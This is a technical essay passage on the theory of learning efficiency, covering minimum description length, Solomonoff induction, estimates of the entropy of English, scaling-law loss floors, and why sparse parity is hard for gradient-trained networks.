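A detailed hypothesis has to shorten the description of the data by more bits than it takes to write down. *A Short Introduction to Model Selection, Kolmogorov Complexity and Minimum Description Length* (2010) explains that Rissanen counted both the number of parameters and the precision of each. With n observations, random variation typically leaves an error of about 1/√n in an estimated parameter, so there's no point in stating it more precisely. That precision takes about (1/2) log2 n bits per parameter, or (k/2) log2 n bits for k parameters.

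The hypothesis that a coin is fair has no parameters to estimate, and encoding 1,000 tosses under it takes 1,000 bits. If 700 tosses come up heads, assuming a 70% chance of heads takes 881 bits for the data and 5 for the parameter, or 886 in all, so the biased coin is the better hypothesis. If 510 tosses come up heads, assuming a 51% chance saves only 0.3 bits on the data and adds 5 for the parameter, so the fair coin is the better hypothesis. Rissanen later derived a more exact formula, given in *A Probabilistic Approach to Lexical Semantic Knowledge Acquisition and Structural Disambiguation*, under which the parameter takes 5.3 bits.

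*Codage arithmetique pour la description d'une distribution* (2007) sets out Rissanen's proof that, for almost all values of the parameters, no method can have an average excess noticeably below (k/2) log2 n once n is large. Unlike Solomonoff's K, this excess grows with the amount of data, because most real numbers have endless digits and more data justify learning more of them. But it grows slowly enough that the excess per observation shrinks towards zero.

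Rissanen's formula doesn't transfer to large neural networks. With Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives 1.4e12 bits, or about 1 bit per token. The data penalty in the re-fitted scaling law averages only about 0.17 bits per token over the same data. Rissanen's result assumes enough data to determine each parameter separately, which a network like Chinchilla doesn't have. Finzi and colleagues warn that the size of a network's parameters can greatly overestimate how much information it has learned.

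*An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) describes other methods, which use real compression programs in place of Kolmogorov complexity. If gzip, for example, compresses two documents together into little more space than it needs for one of them, the documents probably have a lot in common, and a computer can use this to sort texts by subject. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) uses a neural network, with no earlier training on other data, in place of the best possible compressor for visual puzzles. These methods keep the preference for short descriptions, but Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't apply to them because they search only a small part of the space of programs.

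### The falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in his 2008 story *That Alien Message* that a civilisation that thought hard about every bit of data would learn far more from it than scientists usually do. Even Einstein, in his view, used evidence very inefficiently by absolute standards. In the story, people on Earth receive a transmission at one bit per second and examine it as it arrives. After five hours they notice that it began to repeat approximately at the 16,385th bit. They first take it for a two-dimensional picture with four colours per point, then find that neighbouring points differ less in one direction than in the other, which an ordinary picture wouldn't explain.

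Yudkowsky imagines a Bayesian superintelligence connected to a webcam. He writes that it would have invented general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, perhaps not as the theory it considered most likely but as "a hypothesis under direct consideration". The blogger titotal replied in 2023 that a few frames are compatible with far too many theories.

Any three heights measured at equal intervals fit some constant acceleration, so they alone can't test even Galileo's law of falling bodies. Yudkowsky's defenders point out that a frame contains much more than one height. One reader guessed that a program for general relativity might take less than a kilobyte, while the frames could provide megabytes of data.

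Most of the megabytes in three frames of a falling apple describe the apple, the room and the noise in the camera. Evidence changes the relative weight of two theories only where their predictions differ. For an apple falling to the ground, the predictions of Newton's theory and general relativity differ by about one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre that is about a nanometre, while one pixel might cover a millimetre. So after three frames, the ratio between the two theories' weights is still the one set by the prior. If the program for general relativity is 100 bits longer than Newton's, its weight is about 1e-30 of Newton's, and the learner is considering it only in the sense that it gives every program some weight.

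The K-bit bound doesn't support the claim, because it concerns prediction. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* points out, a mixture can predict well without identifying the true hypothesis. An ideal learner could soon predict where the apple will be in the next frame, since Newton's theory, Einstein's and many cruder rules all agree about it. To tell the theories apart, it would need observations on which they disagree, which no amount of computation can supply.

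### Why nobody can run the ideal learner

Solomonoff's learner is incomputable because its exact probabilities depend on which programs will eventually produce the data, and no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will ever do so. A computer can approximate these probabilities by running more programs for longer. The estimates will rise towards the true values, but nobody can tell how close they are.

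The bound also depends on the choice of universal machine. For any string, an engineer could design a machine on which a one-bit program prints it. K can differ between two machines by up to the length of a program that makes one imitate the other. If that program is 1e5 bits long, the difference hardly matters for a source of 1e9 bits, but it could easily reverse the order of two theories of gravity whose K differs by 100 bits. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* proposes using only "natural" machines, without built-in preferences for particular strings, but concedes that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural".

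Computable versions exist, but they take an enormous amount of time. Levin search looks for a program that solves a given problem by running all programs side by side, giving each program of ℓ bits about 2^-ℓ of the computing time. It can take around 2^ℓ times as long as running the right program alone. For a 100-bit program, that factor is about 1e30, so even if the program finished in a single operation, the search could take about 2,500 times the computation used to train Grok 4. For a program of 1e9 bits, the factor has about 300 million digits.

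Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, gives more weight to programs that are fast as well as short. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) analyses two predictors based on this idea, one that takes exponential time and one that takes doubly exponential time. When a source takes only polynomial time to compute, the slower predictor's loss bound is just a logarithmic factor worse than Solomonoff's. So a learner can be computable without needing much more data. The difficulty is finding one that needs nearly as little data and also runs in a reasonable time.

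### What a learner with limited computation can learn

A secure random-number generator can stretch a 256-bit secret key into a billion bits. An ideal learner's total prediction loss on those bits would be little more than the length of the generator's program plus the 256 bits of the key, and it would then predict everything that followed. A practical learner can't predict the bits noticeably better than by guessing, so its total loss is about a billion bits. Both learners see the same data, but only the ideal learner has enough computation to find the regularity in it.

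Finzi and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a time limit, T. They choose the program that runs within T and gives the shortest total description under Rissanen's principle, counting both the program and the data encoded with it. The program's length is the data's "epiplexity", which measures the structure that a learner with this much computation can extract. The bits still needed to encode the data with that program are its time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to such a learner. They prove that the output of a secure generator has almost the maximum possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

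They also tested language models on elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to one of 256 simple rules. The models were trained on 100 million tokens to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces a repetitive pattern, but made no progress on rule 30. They improved slowly on rule 54 and learned a lot of structure from it. An ideal learner that knew the data came from one of the 256 rules would need only 8 bits of information to identify which one, so more data wouldn't have helped the models with rule 30.

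A learner with limited compute may have to learn more than an ideal one. In another experiment with rule 54, models with little compute predicted the final state directly. Finzi and colleagues think they did so by learning about patterns that move along the row and collide. Above a certain compute budget, a model that worked through the intermediate steps became the better choice, and the best program suddenly became much shorter, probably because it now applied the simple rule repeatedly. Similarly, a short program that simulated physics might in principle produce human writing, but no computer could run it, so practical learners may have to learn a much longer description of the world.

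Finzi and colleagues estimate how much a network has learned from the area between its loss curve and its final loss. If the loss follows the scaling law and compute isn't the constraint, the area for D tokens is

b/(1−b) × B × D^(1−b)

For 1e13 tokens, this comes to 5e11 bits with the printed constants and 3e11 with the re-fit, several hundred times the billion bits assumed earlier. Either figure is only a fraction b of the total excess. The rest comes from the excess loss per token that remains when training ends.

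These estimates are rough. A more rigorous method counts the bits needed to train a second network on text generated by the first, and typically gives values several times lower. Both methods measure what existing networks absorb, so their results would change with a better training algorithm and are not limits on learning. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method provides a low-compute signal that could guide training directly.

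The same measurements bear on whether a child's visual experience makes up for hearing so few words. In a small-scale comparison of web text, chess games and small images, the images contained the most total information but the least epiplexity. More than 99% of their information was random detail, such as exact pixel values. In an estimate for 1e12 tokens of each kind of data, language had the most epiplexity and images again had the least. So the number of bits that reach the eye greatly overstates how much there is to learn from them, at least for learners like current networks.

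### Training networks towards the ideal

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) tried to train networks to approximate Solomonoff's learner. They ran random programs of limited length and running time on a universal Turing machine and trained networks to predict the output. A network that minimises its average loss over many sources has to behave like the Bayesian mixture of those sources, so in the limit this procedure leads to Solomonoff's learner. Larger networks did better, and large transformers transferred what they had learned to other tasks. The largest networks matched the best possible predictor on one family of random sources for which that predictor is known.

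One explanation for why a finished language model can learn a new task from a few examples is that its training supplied a prior over tasks. If a task has a prior weight of one in a thousand, a perfectly trained model incurs at most about 10 bits of excess loss while adapting to it. The data that made this possible went into building the prior during training.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that low loss doesn't show that a network weights programs as Solomonoff's learner does. Any good predictor exploits statistical regularities, and a network could do that without anything like a preference for short programs.

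Even a network that comes very close to the ideal on average can fail badly on rare tasks. Li and Teng consider a predictor whose average loss is η bits above that of the ideal mixture. In the worst case, its total squared error on a source of complexity K can be on the order of K + η × 2^K. If η is 0.01 and K is 40, the second term is about 10 billion, while the ideal learner's total squared error is at most 28.

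To prove that such failures are possible, Li and Teng take a sequence whose opening has a very low probability, q, under the mixture. They replace the predictor's first N guesses after that opening with coin flips. This adds at most qN bits to the average loss, so N can be enormous if q is tiny. Tests on typical sources would almost never reveal the change, but on this sequence the predictor would guess at random for a very long time.

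When sources are as common in use as they were in training, the average extra error is only of the order of η. If no task is more than C times as common in use as in training, the average extra error over the ideal mixture is at most of the order of log C + Cη. Developers can reduce C by adding examples of rare but important tasks to the training data, which may be partly why they still pay experts to write examples for each new professional skill.

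## The entropy of language and the floor on prediction error

Someone who knew exactly how people write still could not predict every word. A writer may choose "begin" over "start" for no reason, and a news story may give a number that nobody could have guessed. The entropy rate measures this remaining uncertainty, and no learner's average loss can fall below it. If language models are already close to this floor, better software can improve them only slightly at the task developers first train them on.

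We can quantify this argument with the scaling law. With the constants re-fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla's loss was 0.16 nats per token above the floor. A run with Grok 4's estimated compute, divided optimally between parameters and data but using Chinchilla's methods, would come within about 0.047 nats per token of the floor, or 0.014 bits per character. Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude of software headroom would multiply effective compute by a trillion but could lower that run's loss by at most 0.047 nats, so on this view the headroom may be real but almost worthless.

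### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) used people's knowledge of their own language to measure its entropy. A subject guessed a text one character at a time, from 26 letters and a space, and kept guessing each character until they got it right. The experimenter recorded how many guesses each character took. The passages came from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*. When subjects could see the preceding 100 letters, their first guess was right for 80 characters out of 100, and their second guess for 7 more.

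To estimate entropy from the guesses, Shannon imagined that the subject had an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given a list of how many guesses the subject needed at each position, the twin could recover the text by making that many guesses and keeping the last one. The list therefore contains as much information as the text, and is easier to analyse because most entries are 1.

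If q1 is the share of characters that took one guess, q2 the share that took two, and so on, the upper bound on the entropy is

−(q1 log2 q1 + q2 log2 q2 + ...)

This is the entropy the list would have if each entry were independent of the entries before it. Any dependence between entries would make the true entropy lower.

The lower bound comes from the fact that the shares mix easy positions with hard ones. Shannon proved that the least uncertain mixture consistent with them has a simple form: at each position, some number of characters are equally likely and all the others are impossible. Its entropy is

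2(q2 − q3) log2 2 + 3(q3 − q4) log2 3 + ...

Suppose a perfect guesser needs one guess for 80% of characters and two for the other 20%. The upper bound on entropy is then 0.72 bits per character. The lower bound is 0.4 bits, which is the entropy of a text where 60% of characters are certain and each of the other 40% has two equally likely possibilities.

| Preceding letters the subject could see | Lower bound (bits per character) | Upper bound (bits per character) |
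|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 14 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

A random string of the same 27 symbols would have 4.75 bits per character, so most printed text is redundant. The measurements were rough. The upper bound rose from 2.2 to 2.8 bits when the subject saw six letters instead of five, which can only be sampling error, since an ideal guesser can't do worse with more information. The lower bound also assumes an ideal guesser, though Shannon calculated that it was loose enough to more than offset human mistakes. He thought structure across paragraphs and chapters might reduce the entropy further, but expected estimates at those lengths to become erratic and to depend more on the kind of text.

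### From guesses to bets and computer models

A count of guesses doesn't record how confident the subject was. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, therefore asked people to bet. The subject divides all their money among the 27 symbols, and the money on the correct one pays 27 times the stake. Someone who puts half on the right letter multiplies their money by 13.5, while someone who spreads it evenly ends up where they started. If a subject who began with one dollar has S dollars after n characters, the estimate is

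log2 27 − (1/n) log2 S

This equals the average of −log2 b, where b is the fraction of the money bet on the symbol that came next. It is the same quantity as a language model's loss in bits per character. Over a long text, this average can't stay below the entropy rate, and it reaches that rate if the bets match the true probabilities. Shannon's two bounds generally don't converge to the same value, however long the subject keeps guessing.

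Cover and King used the same biography. *The Puzzling Entropy Rate of Human Languages* (Dębowski, 2018) reports that they estimated 1.25 bits per character when they combined the bets of several people. Kontoyiannis gives their range as 1.25 to 1.35. Both figures are near the top of Shannon's range, as expected from a method that gives only an upper bound.

Later estimates used computers instead of human subjects. For *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) built a model at IBM that predicted each word from the two before it, an idea they called "almost moronic" as linguistics. They trained it on 583 million words and tested it on nearly 6 million characters of varied American prose. Its loss was 1.75 bits per character, of which 1.61 came from the choice of words and the rest from the spelling of unknown words, capital letters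 and spacing. This figure is only loosely comparable with Shannon's, because the model had to predict 95 different characters. Any model's expected loss equals the entropy plus a penalty for its errors, so 1.75 bits was an upper bound on the entropy. Brown and colleagues had no doubt that others would lower it.

They also insisted that the model be built without the test text. That condition is much harder to meet with models trained on a large part of the internet. A model that has memorised a famous novel would make the novel appear to have almost no entropy.

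### Does the entropy keep falling with more context?

Shannon's estimates were still falling at 100 letters, the longest context he had, so they don't show where the decline would stop. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted them on logarithmic axes and concluded that they were approaching zero. If he was right, the total entropy of a passage grows only as the square root of its length. The entropy per character then falls by a factor of ten whenever the context becomes a hundred times longer, and a long enough text almost determines its own continuation. Dębowski calls this last consequence dubious, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes the original conjecture as "now considered too strong".

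A relaxed version gives a passage of n characters the total entropy

H(n) = hn + Bn^β

where h is the entropy rate, which may be positive, and β is between 0 and 1. Telling the two versions apart is difficult, as *L²M* (2025) explains. Researchers often measure long-range structure by how much information the first half of a passage gives about the second half. This is 2H(n/2) − H(n), which works out to

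B × (2^(1−β) − 1) × n^β

The term hn cancels, so even perfect evidence that distant parts of a text share information in this way wouldn't show whether the floor is zero or one bit per character.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how a model's loss changes as the model receives more of the preceding text. They used three published models, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2 (about 1 billion parameters each) and Qwen3 (8 billion), and trained a fourth themselves on at least 100 times less data. They tested all four on nine collections of English, including web pages, Wikipedia, BBC news, stories and two sets of poems.

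With 100 characters of context, the models' losses on web text were within Shannon's bounds. The losses kept falling slowly up to the longest contexts, around 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. Beyond 1,000 characters, the losses of three of the four models agreed almost perfectly. They fell much more slowly than Hilberg's square root predicts, although Scheibner and colleagues consider the decline consistent with an entropy that eventually reaches zero. Wikipedia articles also became steadily easier to predict. Poems had higher losses throughout and seemed to approach a real plateau, but Scheibner and colleagues can't tell whether this comes from poetry itself or from how much of each genre was in the models' training data.

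The average falls for two reasons, which contribute about equally. As a model reads more of a text, a growing share of tokens becomes almost certain, and the other tokens also become somewhat easier to predict. To check that the models weren't creating the effect, Scheibner and colleagues counted pairs of characters in the texts themselves and found that characters thousands of positions apart were still slightly correlated. One possible explanation is that a text has a topic and style that stay the same throughout, and a reader identifies them more and more precisely. If so, the loss would level off once the reader had identified them, but Scheibner and colleagues calculate that for web text it would have to level off below half a bit per character.

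In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026), Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy extended the measurements to documents of about 131,000 tokens. They tested four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 500 historical books and 500 scientific documents. The loss fell with every doubling of the context, over about twelve doublings, and each reduction was roughly a fifth smaller than the one before.

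If that pattern continued indefinitely, the loss would approach a floor. The exponents that Lufkin and colleagues fitted imply that halving the remaining distance to the floor would take 6 to 13 times as much context. They don't estimate the floor itself, and they use differences between losses so that the unknown entropy rate cancels out.

De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, also treats the curves as compatible with a floor. He fits the measurements from Scheibner and colleagues with a constant plus a slowly shrinking term. The shrinking term represents a reader gradually discovering which grammatical rules a document uses. The constant represents choices that context never settles, such as between synonyms. A curve with no visible plateau can therefore still be approaching a positive floor, and nobody has yet measured a context long enough to find one in web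 text.

### What the fitted constant measures

The constant E in the scaling law looks like a more direct measurement. To compare it with Shannon's figures, we need to convert nats per token into bits per character. One nat is 1.44 bits, and Scheibner and colleagues found that tokens average about 4.8 characters in web text and about 4 in stories.

| Fit | E (nats per token) | E (bits per token) | Bits per character at 4.8 characters per token | Bits per character at 4 characters per token |
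|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 2.44 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 2.62 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, C4 text | 1.87 | 2.70 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

These values are close to Shannon's lower bound, but that doesn't establish that E is the entropy of English. The re-fit moves E by about 0.04 bits per character, or 0.13 nats per token, which is nearly the distance between Chinchilla and the corrected floor. The standard error on the re-fitted E is 0.03 nats, more than half of the 0.047 nats estimated to remain for a run of Grok 4's size, so the fit can't show precisely how near the floor is.

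E also depends on how developers tokenize the text and how much of it a model can use as context. A tokenizer that cut the same text into longer pieces would raise the entropy per token without changing the language. Chinchilla processed about 2,000 tokens at a time, and its average loss includes the beginning of each stretch, where it had almost no context. Since longer contexts keep lowering the loss, E is the lowest loss that models with a short context window can reach.

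A developer could also raise or lower E just by changing the mixture of texts. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 925 stories from Reddit. At 3 to 4 characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, about twice the fitted floor. The loss was lower on children's stories and higher on modern poems.

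Zhong and colleagues tried to explain such differences by the way texts divide into parts. Their theory splits a text at random into at most K parts, then splits each part again, and so on down to single tokens. They used language models to divide real stories by meaning, and found that K = 4 best matched the sizes of the resulting pieces. The number of possible divisions then implies an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, close to the measured loss. The agreement is interesting because they didn't choose K to match the loss, and similar calculations for the other genres also came close. But the theory only describes where the divisions fall. It leaves out word choice, grammar and knowledge of the world, and it's hard to see why those should add so little entropy.

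Text written by machines could change the floor too. Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, had 18 models write essays and estimated that the essays had lower entropy than human writing, 0.57 to 0.62 compared with 0.72. The evidence is weak because the method used contexts of no more than six symbols, Scharringhausen admits that there was too little text even for that, and two of the extrapolated entropies are negative, which is impossible. If the finding is right, though, the average loss on web text will fall as machines write more of the web, even if models get no better at predicting human writing.

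Finally, E is an extrapolation, so its value depends on the formula fitted to the losses. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted their models' losses well with curves that had no floor. E could also be higher than the true entropy if text contains regularities that networks of this kind never learn, as happened with the cellular automaton rule 30.

### The cost of halving the reducible loss

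The scaling law also gives the price of moving towards the floor with existing methods. With the best division of compute, the penalties for limited size and limited data stay in a fixed ratio, so halving the reducible loss means halving both. Halving the first takes 2^(1/a) times as many parameters, and halving the second takes 2^(1/b) times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to N times D, so it has to grow by

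2^(1/a) × 2^(1/b) = 2^(1/a + 1/b)

With the printed exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, this is 2^6.51, or about 90.

| Fit | Increase in parameters | Increase in tokens | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 7.7 times | 11.9 times | 91 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 7.3 times | 6.7 times | 49 times |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, C4 text | 7.1 times | 7.1 times | 51 times |

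At the re-fitted rate, reducing Chinchilla's 0.16 nats to 0.08 takes about 3e25 FLOP. The next halving takes about 1.4e27 FLOP, and the one after that about 7e28, more than 100 times Grok 4's estimated compute. Each halving also brings half the improvement of the one before. Some of this slowness may come from language itself. *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) cites proofs that Hilberg's law implies a scaling law of this general shape.

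### What a floor on loss leaves open

The floor on prediction error doesn't determine how much compute it takes to get near it. The factor of 49 follows from the exponents of one family of methods. If a better method doubled both exponents, halving the reducible loss would take only 7 times as much compute. The entropy of English also doesn't rule out a future method that reaches the loss of a Grok 4-sized run with Chinchilla's compute, or with a thousandth of it. The ideal learner has the same floor as any other learner and could approach it with far less data, provided the source has a short enough description. So the floor is not evidence against room downwards, meaning the same ability for less compute.

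It is a more serious objection to the idea that models have room to improve, but only if loss is a good measure of ability. The losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differed by less than 0.03 nats, yet Chinchilla was clearly the better model. Average loss can hide such differences because most tokens are either easy or unpredictable for every model. Suppose predicting one token in a thousand, such as the result of a calculation, requires following a difficult argument. A model that raises its probability for those tokens from 1% to 90% has gained an important skill, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045 nats. The remaining 0.047 nats would leave room for ten improvements of that size.

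Small differences per token also add up over a long text. Suppose a judge knew the exact probability of every passage under both the real source and a model whose loss is 0.047 nats per token above the floor. The judge would typically favour the real source by about 110 to 1 after reading 100 tokens of real text, and by about 1e20 to 1 after 1,000. A model within 3% of the lowest possible loss can therefore still write in a way that differs plainly from its source.

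Two models can also have similar losses without being near the floor. Scheibner and colleagues found nearly the same losses at long contexts in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, which could suggest that the losses had converged on the entropy of the text. But Lufkin and colleagues found that a model's size shifts its loss curve up or down without changing the curve's shape. In both studies the models' own uncertainty mostly matched their average loss, but both groups caution against drawing strong conclusions from this match. A model can be right about its own uncertainty and still have much to learn, just as a forecaster who announces the average chance of rain every day can.

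How people perform at next-token prediction is another reason to doubt that prediction error measures ability. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with language models on how often their first guess was right and on the probabilities they gave. People did worse on both than even a small version of GPT-3. This may be partly because nobody practises assigning probabilities to pieces of words. Despite its better predictions, the small model could do very little of what the people could do.

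Models have become far more capable since they passed people at predicting text. Scheibner and colleagues used models with only a billion parameters to measure the entropy of English, while much larger systems have reached or passed typical human efficiency on tasks such as the games in ARC-AGI-3. Someone who took human-level prediction as a natural end point in 2022 would have expected progress to stop far too early. The entropy floor is a better-founded end point, but it doesn't correspond to human-level ability either. For example, a report may describe an experiment's method and then list the results. To predict those results as well as possible, a model would have to work out what the experimenters could only learn by measuring.

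Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models, rewarding them for working programs and correct answers rather than for imitating text. Much of the entropy of text comes from choices that don't affect these rewards. A model can prove a theorem without predicting whether a mathematician would have written "hence" or "therefore". Its success rate can keep rising after its predictions of ordinary text stop improving, and reinforcement learning may even make those predictions worse.

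## Learning problems where computation is the limit

The entropy of language limits how well any learner can predict text, however much it computes. In other problems, a small amount of data determines the answer, but finding it seems to take an enormous amount of computation. Better software can do little about this if every possible program needs that much computation, but if only one family of programs does, switching to another family could save more computation than any improvement within the first.

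### A light bulb with 1,000 switches

The standard example is sparse parity. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a light bulb controlled by k out of n switches. Flipping any one of the k switches changes the bulb's state, and the others do nothing. We can take the bulb to be on when an odd number of the k switches are on. The learner sees random settings of all n switches, each with the resulting state of the bulb, and has to work out which k switches control it.

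If 10 of 1,000 switches are connected to the bulb, there are about 2.6e23 possible sets of connected switches. A wrong set predicts the bulb correctly half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. Reducing 2.6e23 sets to one takes 78 halvings, so an ideal learner needs about 80 examples. After 80 examples, an average of 0.2 wrong sets still fit the data, and after 90 the average is 0.0002.

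A learner that has found nine of the ten connected switches still predicts the bulb no better than chance, so it can't improve its guess one switch at a time. It could try every set, dropping each one at its first wrong prediction, which comes after two examples on average. This search is computable, unlike Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but it is far too long. It would take about 5e24 simple operations, or five human lifetimes of computation on the central estimate. With 12 connected switches instead of 10, the learner would need only 13 more examples but would have 7,400 times as many sets to try.

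### Learning from averages

A statistical query learner requests estimates of how often a property holds, such as how often the bulb and switch 17 are both on, without seeing individual examples. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) defined this kind of learner because single examples can be mislabelled. The learner specifies a tolerance, τ, with each query, and the answer can be any number within τ of the true frequency. Answering a query from real data requires averaging over roughly 1/τ² examples.

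Kearns proved that anything efficiently learnable from these statistical queries is also efficiently learnable when the labels contain random errors, at any error rate below one half. He also found that statistical queries were enough for practically every kind of problem then known to be efficiently learnable. Parities were a notable exception, which he proved cannot be learned efficiently from statistical queries.

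The reason is that different parities are uncorrelated. If we write the two states of each switch and of the bulb as +1 and −1, the parity of a set is the product of its switches. When we multiply the parities of two different sets, the switches they share cancel out, leaving the parity of the switches that are in only one of the sets. That parity is +1 and −1 equally often.

The useful part of any query is a correlation between the bulb and some function g of the switches, where g takes values between −1 and +1. Since the parities are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with g add to at most 1, so no more than 1/τ² of them can have a correlation of τ or more with g. For the rest, zero is a valid answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses this argument to explain why one query can test only a tiny share of the possibilities.

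If the tolerance τ is 0.01, each answer takes about 10,000 examples and might rule out at most 10,000 of the 2.6e23 sets, so the learner could need 2.6e19 queries. For fixed τ and k, the number of queries grows as n^k.

### How far the bound covers gradient descent

The gradient that guides a network's training is also an average over examples. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out how much it depends on the hidden set. If the target is equally likely to be any of H uncorrelated functions, then

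variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/H

where G is the typical size of the gradient of the network's output. For the 1,000 switches, the part of the gradient that carries information about the hidden set is typically no more than one part in 5e11 of G. Picking out so small a signal from random variation takes on the order of 1e23 examples. The result holds for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't remove the problem.

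Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on parities in which each bit had an even chance of belonging to the hidden set. The networks were wide enough to represent any parity, but with about 30 bits their accuracy did not rise above chance in a reasonable time. The task is hard only because the set is unknown. If the designer knows the set in advance, a suitable network can learn the parity.

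Training can succeed even when the average gradient is nearly uninformative. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) pointed out that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the network after a few examples at a time, might still learn parities, because the right algorithm can reconstruct the hidden set from a list of individual gradients. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, then proved that a network trained on one example at a time can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities, even with some noise in the gradients. But the network is highly contrived. Its initial weights make the training updates carry out the steps of the other algorithm, so there is little practical reason not to run that algorithm directly.

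Whether the trick works depends on both numerical precision and batch size, the number of examples averaged in each update. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that if gradients between −1 and 1 have a precision of ρ, the trick works for any batch smaller than 1/(8ρ), which is 125 examples for a precision of 0.001. With batches well above log(n)/ρ², or about 7 million examples for n = 1,000 switches at the same precision, gradient descent can do no more than a statistical query learner. Neither result covers the batch sizes in between.

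### Networks that learn parities

Ordinary networks start from random weights, and experiments suggest that the bound applies to them too. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested 15 network configurations on parities of k bits hidden among n, with k from two to four and n equal to 10, 20 or 30. Every configuration succeeded on every problem in at least 20% of trials with a suitable learning rate, usually within 100,000 updates. On these small problems, the number of updates grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, which is close to the theoretical prediction. The exponent increased with n, so the results don't show that ordinary training would stay near the predicted number of updates with 1,000 bits.

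In most runs the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that the network makes progress throughout the flat stretch. If it were searching at random, some of the million runs would have succeeded near the start, and none did. At the start, the average gradient for a connected bit differs very slightly from that for an unconnected one, and each update adds a little to the right weights. In a simplified network that the researchers could analyse exactly, each of the right weights grows at a rate proportional to the product of the others, so they all grow slowly while they are small, then very quickly.

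The initial difference shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed to detect it grows as n^(k−1). Gradient descent therefore needs far more data than the roughly k log n examples that would identify the set. A flat loss curve is also poor evidence that a network has stopped learning, since a skill may develop for most of the training run before it affects the loss.

### Trading data for width and compute

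Edelman and colleagues turned the statistical query bound into a trade-off between resources. Let r be the number of parameters, T the number of updates and τ the error in each gradient. If

r × T / (τ² × δ) ≤ ½ × (number of possible sets)

then for at least one hidden set, training has a probability of at least 1 − δ of learning nothing about it. The bound assumes that the errors in the gradient hide as much as possible, which real rounding and sampling errors may not do.

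Estimating a gradient to within error τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so the bound roughly sets a minimum for the number of parameters times updates times batch size. For 10 switches among 1,000, training fails at least half the time if that product is below 6.6e22. A network with a billion parameters and a million updates would need about 66 million examples per update, even though 80 examples contain enough information to determine the answer. At six operations per parameter per example, any combination of model size, updates and batch size that meets the minimum takes at least 4e23 FLOP, about two thirds of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. Logarithmic factors would change this FLOP estimate somewhat.

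A wider network can make up for a shortage of data. Suppose each neuron starts out connected to 20 random switches out of 100, and four switches control the bulb. About one neuron in 800 starts connected to all four, and it has so few irrelevant connections that it needs roughly 1/125 of the data. A wide network is likely to contain some of these neurons. In about 200,000 training runs, Edelman and colleagues found that wider networks needed less data and fewer updates, and succeeded more often.

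In this case, the learner clearly needs less data when it uses more compute, which is how some researchers explain the difference between people and language models. But no amount of compute reduces the number of examples needed below about 80. And because the extra compute is used to search through more possibilities, it would explain human efficiency only if the brain searches in a similar way.

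### An algorithm outside the class

A student with a textbook on linear algebra can solve the noise-free problem on a laptop. Write 1 for a switch that is on and 0 for one that is off, and let s1, s2 and so on be unknowns that are 1 for connected switches and 0 for the rest. Each example then gives the equation

s1 × x1 + s2 × x2 + ... + s1000 × x1000 = y

in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, with y equal to 1 if the bulb is on. A little over 1,000 examples almost always provide enough independent equations to find all the unknowns. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of subtracting equations from one another, solves them in about 1e9 operations.

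That is more than 14 orders of magnitude below the minimum for gradient descent. The reduction comes from combining examples. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) stress that their impossibility result applies only to a model that processes each example separately and learns from the averaged gradient. The barrier therefore applies to a particular class of learners, though that class includes networks trained in the usual way.

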